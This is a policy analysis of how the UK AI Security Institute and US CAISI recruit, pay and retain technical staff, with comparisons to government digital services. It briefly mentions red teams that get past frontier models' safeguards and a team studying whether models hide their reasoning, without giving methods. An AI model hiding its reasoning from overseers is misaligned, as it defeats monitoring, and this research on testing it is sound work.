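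A small core may be too weak to contradict the firms it oversees. The energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard collapsed after their auditors had failed badly. Brundage and colleagues themselves blame such failures on auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI auditors would also have only a few large clients, so an auditor might not survive losing one and would know this when writing its report. An official who has never run such an audit would struggle to identify what the report left out.

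Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the non-profit board that oversees company auditors in the United States. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, while the government would have the final say over its standards. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, look for ways to pay auditors that do not depend on the client, and impose a waiting period on people moving between AI companies and audit work.

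These measures address the conflict of interest better than the lack of skill. A non-profit board could presumably pay more than the civil service, but it would still have to recruit people who can recognise a weak test. Waiting periods would slow that recruitment if they applied to the board's staff, since many of the best candidates work at AI companies.

### The facts in dispute

The two camps are closer than they first appear. The UK government promised in 2023 to support private evaluators and not to compete with them, and the Institute for Progress sets aside money for contractors in its budget for CAISI. Hardly anyone proposes that the state should have no experts, or that it should do everything itself. The disagreements that remain, including those with Hadfield and Clark, turn largely on seven matters of fact:

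- Recruitment. The Institute for Progress treats this mainly as a question of funds and pay rules. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could do it at the necessary scale.
- Retention. The Tech Force assumes that one or two years of service is useful. Building and interpreting evaluations may take longer to learn, and the British institute's careers page now lists Irving as its former chief scientist.
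- Political durability, which covers both survival and influence. A change of government, or a president's change of mind, could leave an institute's staff in place with nothing important to do.
- The quality of the work. If the innovation claim is right, even well-qualified staff will mostly borrow their methods, and their tests may tell companies nothing new.
- Access to models and to the companies that build them. Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements, and the Center for a New American Security expects voluntary sharing with the US government to prove insufficient as openness becomes more costly for the companies.
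- Outside help. If contractors and grantees do the most difficult parts of an institute's work, its success is better evidence for a public core than for a self-sufficient public laboratory.
- Generality. The British institute had generous funding, strong political backing and a capital city with many AI researchers. A smaller state, or an ordinary regulator of banks or medicines, may be able to copy very little of that.

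## How the UK AI Security Institute recruited its researchers

The British government set up AISI in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in funding. It renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, then turned it into an institute that November. In its first months, the taskforce had no results to show applicants, so it had to attract them with its purpose, its money and the people who had already joined.

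### From a taskforce to about 200 staff

The taskforce recruited well-known people first. The AI Security Institute's summaries of its early progress reports show that by 7 September 2023, eleven weeks into its work, the taskforce had recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. By the end of October it had added leaders from OpenAI and from Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and had tripled the capacity of its research team. Another 23 researchers had joined by 5 February 2024, and by 20 May the technical team had more than 30 members.

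These early reports describe recruitment generously. An adviser such as Bengio does not run evaluations. The February report also mentioned a leader from DeepMind, presumably Geoffrey Irving. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he left DeepMind to join in December 2023 but did not officially start until April 2024.

The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advert for a new head, *Director AISI*, put its staff at about 200, with more than 100 in technical posts. The technical staff had grown from just over 30 to just over 100 in 25 months, a net gain of about three people a month. In the institute's first winter, 23 researchers joined at a rate of about seven a month, but that figure does not subtract departures, so the difference does not prove that hiring slowed.

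Some reports give a much smaller total. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May 2026, gives "roughly 100 employees", which probably means only the technical staff. The choice of figure matters when comparing AISI with another institute, because close to half of AISI's staff work on policy, operations and other non-technical tasks.

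The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives its current funding as £66 million per financial year. Larger sums in the press presumably cover several years. *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint, mentions £240 million that the government granted in 2025, which would last between three and four years at that rate. The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that ministers promised an additional £120 million on 24 October 2026. Spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget by about 60 per cent. The trade association techUK had asked for an increase and welcomed this one in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

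Researchers' pay is a modest part of this money. Even if 100 people each earned £145,000, the top of the ordinary technical scale, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £66 million. The number of researchers AISI can employ is therefore probably limited less by its budget than by what it is allowed to pay each person, how quickly it can vet and train recruits, and how many suitable people apply.

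### What AISI did differently

Hiring research leaders early gave AISI people who could judge other specialists. It also helped attract later applicants, since researchers care who they work with. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which has a September 2026 deadline, names the team's two leaders and promises colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. The team attacks the safeguards of frontier models to find out whether criminals could get past them.

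AISI also tests technical skill directly. According to its *Careers* page, applicants for technical posts send a CV and a short statement, then complete one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews. The institute's leaders take part in the last stage. Even for non-technical posts, AISI does not insist on the STAR format, in which civil service candidates describe a situation, a task, an action and a result. Few machine-learning researchers have learned this format, so it puts them at a disadvantage.

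Nationality is probably the most important exception. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and will sponsor their visas, while its policy and operations staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Those rules admit British, Irish and many Commonwealth citizens, and people with certain settled or residence rights. An American or Chinese researcher without such rights could not normally join a British ministry, and a large share of the people who know frontier models come from those two countries. Xander Davies, the American who co-leads the red team, joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

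In May 2024, AISI announced an office in San Francisco, partly so that it could hire researchers there. Its careers page now lists jobs in London and, for some posts, six other British towns and cities, but does not mention California.

Some people can join without giving up another career. AISI takes staff on secondment, a temporary loan from another employer, and hires others as consultants. Chris Summerfield, one of its two research directors, also leads a laboratory at Oxford. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to make transfers of experts possible, and in 2025 their governments repeated the aim of exchanging staff. These arrangements widen the pool of recruits but make the headcount harder to interpret, because a professor who spends two days a week at AISI and a full-time engineer may each count as one member of technical staff.

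The institute could also offer researchers resources for their work, including priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Irving had assumed leaving DeepMind meant setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. He now calls this "a bad take". He still thinks some work is easiest inside an AI company, such as training at full scale or studying the internals of the newest models, but he found far more scope for independent research than he had expected. Other senior researchers at AI companies may share his earlier assumption and never apply.

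Irving also writes that friction with the rest of government fell over time because AISI gained more freedom by producing results. If he is right, the institute owes its unusual hiring rules partly to its early success, and its first recruits had to accept more of the ordinary civil service rules than later recruits do.

### The rules that remained

Every new member of staff has to pass a criminal record check and the baseline security check for government work. Other requirements depend on the post. The red team strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a July 2026 advert for an engineer to protect AISI's own systems, requires security clearance, which is a higher level, and says that applicants should normally have lived in the United Kingdom for the past five years. The careers page gives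 a shorter usual minimum of two years for both the counter-terrorist check and security clearance, and ten years for developed vetting, the highest level.

Foreign researchers can therefore join AISI but may at first be limited to some of its work. Someone who arrives from California could start attacking safeguards after the baseline check, but would normally wait years for the clearance that some posts require. The foreign experts AISI works hardest to attract may thus wait longer than most of their colleagues to see the government's secret intelligence on real attackers.

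Civil service selection rules also still apply to the institute's most senior posts. In June 2026 the institute advertised for two equal leaders: a director, responsible for policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer, responsible for the science. It promised to fill both posts on merit through "fair and open competition", under principles that the independent Civil Service Commission enforces. Candidates had to submit a two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words for officials to assess against published criteria. Shortlisted candidates faced an informal conversation on stage, a take-home task, an exercise with staff and a panel interview.

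These rules guard against ministers giving jobs to friends, which justifies some delay. But a famous researcher courted by several companies may not want to go through such a long hiring process. In its *Chief Research Officer* advert, the AI Security Institute said that candidates who did not meet the nationality requirement could join by an alternative route, subject to approval, but warned that this could delay their start.

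Financial interests can hinder recruitment in Britain as well as in the United States. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to be worth $900 billion soon. Hogarth told the New York Times that the choice was expensive but right. An engineer with a family and most of her savings in company shares might decide differently.

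### Who came, and who leads AISI now

AISI's senior recruits have included people with experience of building advanced AI. Irving had spent years at OpenAI and DeepMind. Pawan Mudigonda, now a research director alongside Summerfield, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to devise better algorithms. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer in 2024, had also worked at OpenAI, but as head of its governance team, which is different experience from training models. Summerfield's Oxford laboratory studies how humans process information. Leung's and Summerfield's backgrounds are useful to a body that advises ministers and studies how AI influences people, but neither shows that AISI can attract experts in elicitation.

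AISI's directors have mostly come from government. The first, Oliver Ilott, had run the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office and worked on the government's COVID-19 response, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. When he moved to a more senior post in August 2025, AISI appointed Adam Beaumont as interim director, Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

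Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete became director, as UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete, a technology entrepreneur, led the creation of AISI while he was the Prime Minister's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, according to his biography, *Henry De Zoete*. He had earlier advised a Conservative education secretary and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, as Trendall noted in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). His appointment by a Labour government suggests that the institute has cross-party support.

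His chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, is an example of the institute's continuity below its directors. Burnikell is a career civil servant who was head of safety at the original taskforce, according to *Nate Burnikell*, and later led AISI's research and evaluation teams.

AISI also changed ministries in July 2026, when the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which works for the Prime Minister (*Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Two months later Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and AI adviser to the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the change to personal circumstances. She is now vice-chair and advises a new AI taskforce at the centre of government.

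The scientific leadership is less settled. Irving has left for family reasons and plans to start a non-profit in California. AISI advertised for a chief research officer at £230,000 to £240,000, but more than five months later, in late November 2026, its published list of leaders included de Zoete and the two research directors but no chief research officer. Someone may have accepted the job and not yet started, as Irving once did. But if the post is still empty, AISI is struggling to fill its most senior scientific job even at a salary far above its normal scale.

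### How much a headcount proves

Some "technical staff" jobs are much harder to fill than others. For the July 2026 security post, AISI wanted a strong software engineer who was interested in security and would learn more about it on the job. This is a sensible way to hire, because it recruits from a large pool of engineers and trains them for a field with few specialists. But even an excellent recruit of this kind would be weak evidence that a government can compete for the few hundred people who have trained frontier models.

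Seniority varies as much. The red team advert invites applications at every level from junior to principal researcher, and Davies was leading the team's work at 25. AISI tells applicants that talented people will "own important problems early". Young researchers can be very good at breaking models, and Davies's team got past the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours. But headcount doesn't measure experience, since a technical staff of 100 could include sixty experienced researchers or fifteen.

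A bigger weakness is that the staff counts come from AISI itself, often in recruitment material that is not always carefully written. In both of its June 2026 adverts, AISI claims that it became a leading institution "in less than two years", though it was then more than two and a half years old. Its website still placed it in the science department in November, four months after the government had announced the department's break-up. The figure of more than 100 staff may also be out of date, and could be too high or too low.

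Outsiders have praised the institute without examining its personnel records. techUK, which represents technology companies, called it "a genuine source of technical expertise" while congratulating the government on a policy techUK had lobbied for. New York Times reporters watched the red team at work and heard that many staff had turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars. That would be excellent evidence against the recruitment claim if someone could establish how many had done so. The same article describes recruiting as a challenge.

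The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, which the committee needed for an inquiry into AI and work. The delay shows that even a committee of MPs can struggle to question the institute, but it coincided with a new director and a new parent department, and we can learn little about the researchers from it.

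Vacancies are hard to interpret as well. On 12 October 2026 an AI Security Institute job board showed eight entries, but four of these only invited expressions of interest, including one for research directors. By late November the careers page listed no open technical posts. AISI may have filled them all, or it may have been waiting for the new money before advertising again. Competition may soon come from inside government too. The October package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which the AI minister expects to bring together "world-leading scientific expertise" (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The lab will presumably want some of the same biologists as AISI.

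Despite these doubts, the British record refutes the strongest form of the recruitment claim. The government had no such team in early 2023, but it employed more than 30 technical staff a year later and more than 100 by 2026. They included scientists who had led or done research at the leading AI companies. Exaggeration in the institute's own figures could not plausibly account for all of this. It is less certain that AISI can hire enough people for the hardest work, such as elicitation, or find new scientific leaders whenever it needs them, given the apparent gap at the top.

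AISI could settle much of this by publishing the number of applications and offers for each type of post, how long each vacancy stayed open, and how many candidates dropped out over vetting or visas. Headcount alone doesn't show how much researchers want to work there. If AISI fills 20 posts in a year, it might have made 22 offers and had nearly all of them accepted, or made 60 and been turned down by two-thirds of its chosen candidates.

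British government units can publish some details of their hiring. Sovereign AI, which invests in British AI companies, disclosed in its *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) that more than 60 candidates competed for its managing partner's job over three months and five stages. For AISI, the most useful single figure would be how often experienced researchers accepted its offer when they also had one from a frontier developer.

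## Pay, length of stay and the arithmetic of keeping staff

AISI built up its technical staff while paying far less than the companies whose models they test. Whether a government can keep such a team depends on how large the pay gap is and how soon the people who accept it leave.

### What the jobs pay

AISI's ordinary technical salaries go up to £145,000. In the AI Security Institute's *Control Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, that was made up of £74,605 in civil service base salary and £70,395 in technical talent allowance. Technical staff receive the allowance with their normal pay and can spend it as they like, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The main difference from base salary is that AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to an employee's pension and nothing on the allowance. At the top salary the contribution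 is about £21,600, which brings the package to about £166,600. If the whole £145,000 were base salary, the contribution would be about £42,000.

The top salary has been £145,000 for some time. An older advert from the AI Security Institute (AISI) split it into £68,770 of base salary and £76,230 of allowance, with a pension contribution of about £19,900. The base had risen to £71,525 by June 2026 and to its present level by September, and each time AISI cut the allowance by the same amount. The pension contribution grew by about £1,700, but the cash on offer stayed the same while prices rose. AISI's first adverts, in November 2023, offered £85,000 to £135,000, according to the technology news site The Stack.

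Most recruits earn well below the maximum. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* to join a team that studies whether models hide their reasoning. It expected to pay £85,000 to £95,000, or perhaps the next level up for an exceptional candidate. It asked scientists who applied to have hands-on research experience with large language models.

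The American institute's pay ceiling is almost the same. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 notice for a research scientist at CAISI, gives a range of $120,579 to $195,200. Two months later, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) listed $121,785 to $197,200. The upper figures match the legal limit on most ordinary federal salaries, which leaves little room to reward seniority. CAISI uses two pay bands, and a post elsewhere in NIST in the lower band had a maximum of $187,093 (NIST, 2026). Promotion to the higher band, which is for people who have led technical teams, could therefore raise the maximum salary by only about $10,000.

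The New York Times article on AISI converts £145,000 to about $195,000, so a higher pay ceiling than America's does not explain Britain's recruiting success. However, CAISI hires in Washington and San Francisco, where private employers probably pay more than in London.

OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 in May 2026 for a safety researcher to study the risks of AI that helps build better AI, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. The public institutes do similar work, so the comparison is fair. The table uses the same exchange rate as the New York Times.

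| Post | Advertised salary | Approximate value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AISI technical staff, September 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000 | $87,000 to $195,000 |
| AISI chief research officer, June 2026 | £230,000 to £240,000 | $309,000 to $323,000 |
| CAISI technical staff, February 2026 | $121,785 to $197,200 | $122,000 to $197,000 |
| OpenAI safety researcher, May 2026 | $295,000 to $445,000 | $295,000 to $445,000 |

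OpenAI's minimum salary for this post is about one and a half times the normal maximum at either institute. AISI's chief research officer, who would direct all of its science, would earn near the bottom of OpenAI's range for one researcher.

These figures leave out equity (shares or options in the employer), which neither government can offer. Many AISI staff reportedly turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Most of that was presumably equity, since salaries like OpenAI's are too low to account for it. A stake in Anthropic worth $100,000 in early 2023 would be worth $22.5 million at the $900 billion valuation the company seemed about to reach in May 2026, before allowing for new shares issued in between. Someone who joins Anthropic now receives shares at the higher price and has no reason to expect the same gain.

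### Why Britain pays an allowance

A civil servant's base pay depends mainly on grade. To pay researchers £145,000 in base salary, a ministry would have to raise the pay of everyone at that grade or create a new grade. The allowance lets it pay a small group more without changing the rest of the pay scale. The civil service has a special pay framework for digital and data specialists, but AISI keeps its research posts outside it because it says they need deeper knowledge of frontier AI.

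A general pay rise would also be subject to Treasury controls. The Cabinet Office's *Civil service pay remit guidance 2026 to 2027* requires a department to get further approval from Treasury ministers before raising its pay costs by more than 3.5 per cent in a year.

Pay that includes the allowance is still subject to the separate controls on high salaries. HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) requires approval for any new appointment with total pay above £174,000, counting allowances but not a normal pension. When AISI began, the threshold was £150,000 (HM Treasury, *Senior Pay Guidance 2023*, 2023), which probably explains why AISI set its top technical salary at £145,000. The Treasury raised the threshold in 2025 (Markson, *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*, 2025), but AISI did not raise that salary.

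AISI could therefore pay up to £29,000 more without passing the threshold. Giving that rise to 100 people would cost £2.9 million a year before employer taxes and pensions, or about 4 per cent of AISI's £66 million budget. The controls require officials to justify higher salaries, such as the chief research officer's, but do not forbid them.

### Why some people accept less

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, had reasons for leaving DeepMind that a pay rise would not have removed. He was uneasy that safety work inside an AI company also speeds up progress in AI, and he called it "a personal relief" to do work he was confident was good overall. He also gained influence quickly at AISI, where officials asked him in his first few days to check the technical wording of the commitments that AI companies were about to make at a summit in Seoul, as he recalls in *Reflections on AISI*.

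Younger researchers may be drawn more by the benefit to their careers. Irving argues that few places offer someone early in a career the same mix of public purpose, advanced research and guidance from leading scientists. AISI also gives its staff early access to models from several companies, which no single developer could do, and lets them publish. A researcher can leave after two or three years with a reputation and a good idea of how the different companies' safeguards compare. Some AISI staff call this a "tour of duty", meaning a few years spent in government by someone who expects to return to industry or academia.

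This makes hiring easier and retention harder, because the same experience that attracts people also brings them better offers.

Other employers can appeal to the same motives. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team in 2026 and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI because he thought the stakes were so high, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). His choice is good evidence that a researcher with excellent private offers will give up money for a cause, but he joined METR, the non-profit evaluator, rather than a government.

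All of this evidence comes from individuals, most of whom took the lower-paid job and have reason to speak well of it. A survey of people who turned AISI down would be more informative. Without one, it is hard to tell whether AISI loses its preferred candidates mainly because of pay, because of vetting and location, or because they doubt that government work matters.

### Who has left

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has lost most of the leaders it had at the start of 2026. Its website then listed a director, a chief technology officer, a chief scientist and a research director, Chris Summerfield. By late November, only Summerfield was still in the same post. Yarin Gal, another research director, had also left that role.

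None of those whose next job is known went to an AI company. Beaumont went back to GCHQ. Irving planned to start a non-profit for research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and to stay on as an adviser to AISI. Besides becoming vice-chair, Leung took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office. Irving and Leung both gave family or personal reasons, and neither mentioned money.

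UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped to create the institute, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser. Irving, who started in April 2024, also stayed for about two years. These cases suggest that a two-year stay is a reasonable assumption for some senior people, though two cases are too few to establish an average.

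The best-known people to leave CAISI were political appointees or administrators. Chris Fall resigned as director after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, and the White House had earlier removed another director after four days. Fall had previously held posts at the Department of Energy and the White House science office, so his resignation is weak evidence of what it takes to keep a machine-learning engineer.

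The press reports when leaders leave, but usually not when an engineer moves to Anthropic after eighteen months. Losing several such engineers from one testing team could do more harm than a change of director. There is little public information about these departures at either institute.

CAISI's terms may also push some people out. Under NIST's job notice for CAISI technical staff, the agency can extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition. Recruits may also have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them serves the public interest. Someone deciding whether to give up a secure post and unvested shares will take that risk into account.

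### Shares, conflicts and later jobs

A tester who owns shares in a company can gain or lose money from the result of a test. American criminal law forbids federal employees from working on matters that would directly affect their financial interests. CAISI's technical staff must also file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards.

Selling the shares solves the conflict but can be costly, as it was for AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, who sold his stake in Anthropic. It may also be difficult, because staff of a private company can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. The alternative is for the employee to avoid all work on that company. Colleagues in a large ministry could easily take over that work, but so few companies build frontier models that a tester who had to avoid even one might miss much of the institute's work.

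AI companies are the obvious next employers for many testers, who might go easy on a company they hope to join. In Britain, senior civil servants need approval for outside jobs they take within two years of leaving. In the United States, former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a substantial personal part. Neither rule is a general ban on working for an AI company.

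A stricter waiting period would protect the institute's credibility but make the job worth less. Suppose a researcher spends two years at AISI on $195,000 a year and then must wait six months without pay before taking a job at $370,000, the middle of OpenAI's advertised range. The wait costs the researcher $185,000 in lost pay, or $92,500 for each year of service, which is nearly half the AISI salary. A government that wants long waiting periods would do better to pay people while they wait.

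### How many people a team has to hire

If a team's size is steady, its headcount equals its hires per year multiplied by the average stay in years. A team of 100 whose members stay two years on average needs 50 hires a year. If they stay four years, it needs 25, so keeping staff longer makes recruitment easier even if no more people apply.

Between May 2024 and June 2026, AISI's technical staff grew by about 34 people a year and averaged roughly 65. If the average stay was two years, about 33 people would have left each year, and AISI would have had to hire about 67 a year to replace them and still grow at that rate. If the average stay was four years, about 16 would have left each year, and AISI would have needed about 50 hires. Both estimates assume that people were equally likely to leave at any point in their time at AISI. Actual departures may have been fewer because so many of the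 staff were new.

Vacancies and training reduce how much work a team gets done. A hypothetical institute with 100 posts takes six months to fill each vacancy, including vetting, and each recruit needs another three months before contributing anything. If S is the average stay in years, the share of posts filled is S ÷ (S + 0.5), and the share held by someone fully at work is (S − 0.25) ÷ (S + 0.5).

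| Average stay | Hires a year | Posts filled | People fully at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67 | 67 | 50 |
| 2 years | 40 | 80 | 70 |
| 4 years | 22 | 89 | 83 |

The two-year team here needs 40 hires a year rather than 50 because a fifth of its posts are always empty. One-year tours look especially poor, because the institute would have to hire 67 people a year to get the work of 50. That is a serious objection to using very short tours for testing frontier models, although a one-year recruit might still be useful on a well-defined software project.

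Security clearance makes short stays even more of a problem. It usually requires two years' residence, so a researcher who arrives from abroad and leaves after two years may never do any of AISI's more sensitive work. If people are equally likely to leave at any time, about 37 per cent will still be there after two years when the average stay is two years, compared with about 61 per cent when the average is four.

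Short stays also leave an institute with less experienced staff. If everyone serves exactly two years and recruits arrive at an even rate, the average member of staff has been there for only one. Many would still be learning how to interpret an evaluation, with few experienced colleagues to learn from. But AI methods change quickly, and a recruit straight from a frontier company may know techniques that a five-year veteran has missed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, deliberately hires its programme managers for fixed terms. A testing body could combine permanent staff, who design evaluations and train recruits, with specialists on fixed terms.

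Short stays cause the most difficulty where skills are scarcest. Suppose 16 of the 100 posts need experts in elicitation. The institute has to persuade eight such experts to join every year if they stay for two years, but only four if they stay for four.

### What would keep people longer

Faster hiring is probably the cheapest improvement. In the example above, cutting the time to fill a vacancy from six months to three would raise the two-year team's working strength from 70 people to 78, almost as much as persuading everyone to stay for a third year, which would raise it to 79. An institute also has much more control over how fast it hires than over personal reasons for leaving, such as a family's wish to move back to California. It can start security checks as soon as it makes an offer and give recruits unclassified work while they wait.

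Higher pay would help AISI recruit some candidates but would make hardly any difference to others. A hypothetical researcher who earns $300,000 a year at an AI company, plus $1 million a year in shares, would lose about $1.1 million a year by moving to AISI's top salary. The £29,000 rise (about $39,000) that AISI could give without passing the Treasury's threshold would close less than 4 per cent of that gap. The same rise could easily persuade a university scientist, a non-profit evaluator or a security engineer with an offer of $230,000 to join. It might also persuade a current employee with growing children to stay for another two years.

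Bonuses tied to staying could target that last group. The Treasury counts performance pay separately from salary, and central approval is needed only for arrangements above £25,000. A bonus just for staying would need a different justification, but AISI could at least reward people whose work improves in their third and fourth years. Steady increases in the allowance would be simpler. If AISI treats its existing staff as it treats applicants, a researcher at the top of the scale gets no extra money when civil service pay rises.

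Secondments can avoid the pay limits. Under the Treasury's rules, the government needs no special approval if a private employer lends it someone who earns £250,000 and charges it only £100,000 of that salary. This suits specialists from security consultancies or drug companies, but it would work badly for researchers from AI developers, because the company being tested would be paying part of the tester's salary and would expect the tester to return.

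American financial regulators have moved their pay furthest from the ordinary federal scale. In 1989, after many savings institutions had failed, Congress let the federal banking regulators set their own salaries, and in 2002 it gave the Securities and Exchange Commission similar freedom. These agencies compete for staff with banks and law firms. Several also get their money from the institutions they supervise, so taxpayers do not fund the higher salaries.

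A similar law could let CAISI's successor offer an experienced engineer $250,000 or $300,000, close to the lower end of OpenAI's advertised salaries. Paying 50 people $100,000 more than the present ceiling would cost only $5 million a year before benefits. Funding those salaries through fees would be harder than in banking, because an institute that depended on four or five frontier developers, rather than thousands of banks, would be vulnerable if one of them resisted. Congress could fund the higher salaries directly, but the institute would still be unable to match an offer that consists mostly of shares.

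## Earlier attempts: government digital services and DARPA programme managers

Governments hired technologists on special terms long before they tested AI models. Since the early 2010s, government digital services in Britain and the United States have hired software engineers and designers to fix public websites. The Pentagon's DARPA has relied on temporary experts for decades. These bodies are old enough to show what happens after the first recruits leave and a new government takes office.

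### Britain's Government Digital Service

In 2010 the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox advised British ministers to replace the government's many websites with one, and to give a central team authority over it. The Cabinet Office set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) the next year. Its first head, Mike Bracken, came from the Guardian newspaper and recruited designers and programmers from media and technology companies. Some became civil servants, while others worked as contractors, who cost more but fell outside civil service pay limits. In October 2012 GDS's new site, GOV.UK, replaced the government's two main websites, one for citizens and one for businesses.

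GDS did much worse with GOV.UK Verify, a service that let people prove their identity online. GDS had expected 25 million users by 2020. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, counted 3.6 million in its *Investigation into Verify* (2019) and found that fewer than half of the expected public services were using it. Good engineers could not solve this alone, because GDS had no way to make large departments adopt Verify, and the tax authority kept its own login system.

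Bracken left in 2015, a few months after Francis Maude, the minister who had protected the team. Several of Bracken's senior colleagues then left too. GDS survived under governments of both main parties, but in 2021 ministers gave part of its role to a new office, and in 2025 a Labour government merged the two. AISI relies on similar backing, so it is more likely to be weakened, as GDS was, than closed.

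### The US Digital Service and 18F

The American teams grew out of the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the government's website for selling health insurance, in October 2013. The site had cost $300 million, but only six people signed up on the first day. The Obama administration recruited more than 40 designers and engineers from private companies and gave them four months to repair it, which they did. *Mobilizing Tech Talent* (Anastasoff and Smith, 2018) attributes their success to the recruits' experience with large commercial websites, but also to the clear mandate and broad authority they received.

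In 2014 the White House created the US Digital Service (USDS) to send similar teams to other agencies. Recruits served tours of duty of three months to four years. Engineers and designers assessed candidates in their own fields, and the service hired experienced recruiters to approach people who were not looking for a job. According to USDS's *Hiring Top Technical Talent from the Private Sector*, the average wait for a conditional offer fell from 55 business days in late 2015 to 34 in the third quarter of 2016. The time taken by security checks fell from 67 days to 20. The service had hired 196 experts by September 2016.

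According to the service's own figures, a federal office can more than halve its hiring time within a year without a new law. Vetting staff to handle secret intelligence takes longer than vetting them to build a website, so an AI institute could not expect as large an improvement.

One team went to the Department of Veterans Affairs, where fewer than 10 per cent of people applying for health care used the online form. The team asked veterans what frustrated them, tested new versions of the form with them, and combined hundreds of web portals into one site, Vets.gov. By 2018 more than 1.6 million veterans had logged in.

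The other team, 18F, belonged to the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. It hired people for two years, with an option to extend for two more, under powers that let it skip the usual competition. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016) records that the team grew from 33 staff in April 2014 to 201 in March 2016. Almost 80 per cent of them were in the top two grades of the ordinary federal pay scale, and 27 earned its highest salary. It seems the ordinary scale could pay web developers enough if an agency was willing to use the top of it.

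18F had to charge agencies for its work, but it charged too little to cover its costs and had lost a total of $31.66 million by June 2016. Staff spent only 48 per cent of their time on work that agencies paid for, and they often started projects before anyone had signed a contract. The inspector general quotes one official who thought it might be worth losing another $2.5 million to bring 100 more good people into government.

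*Digital Service Programs* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most clients were satisfied. Of the project managers who gave an opinion, 23 of 26 were satisfied with 18F and all nine were satisfied with USDS. But GAO also found that USDS had measures for only one of its overall goals. Its December 2016 report to Congress shows that this goal was to bring technical talent into public service. USDS could therefore prove more easily that it hired well than that its hires had improved government. It later pointed to the results of individual projects, and by 2024 the White House budget office had told GAO that it would take no further action on GAO's recommendation.

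### What became of the American teams

At a 2016 hearing, members of the House asked whether short rotations from private companies were sustainable (Nextgov, *House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams*, 2016). Both teams nevertheless survived the change of president in 2017. The first Trump administration's management plan praised USDS, which went on to work on Medicare payments and small business loans.

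In January 2025 the second Trump administration issued an executive order that renamed USDS the US DOGE Service, after Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, and placed a temporary cost-cutting body inside it. The day after the inauguration, visitors from the White House questioned the staff about their qualifications and politics. *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse* (Slodysko and Tau, 2025) reports that the service dismissed about 40 people in February, only one of them an engineer. Of the about 65 who remained, 21 resigned together on 25 February. They wrote that they would not use their skills to put sensitive data at risk or dismantle public services.

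The service went from roughly 105 people in January 2025 to 44 about a month later. By April 2026 it had about 90, according to FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says*, so the headcount had nearly recovered. But comparing only the January 2025 and April 2026 headcounts would miss much of what changed. Many of the staff were new, and some of the old work had gone, including Direct File, a free government service for filing tax returns that the administration had ended.

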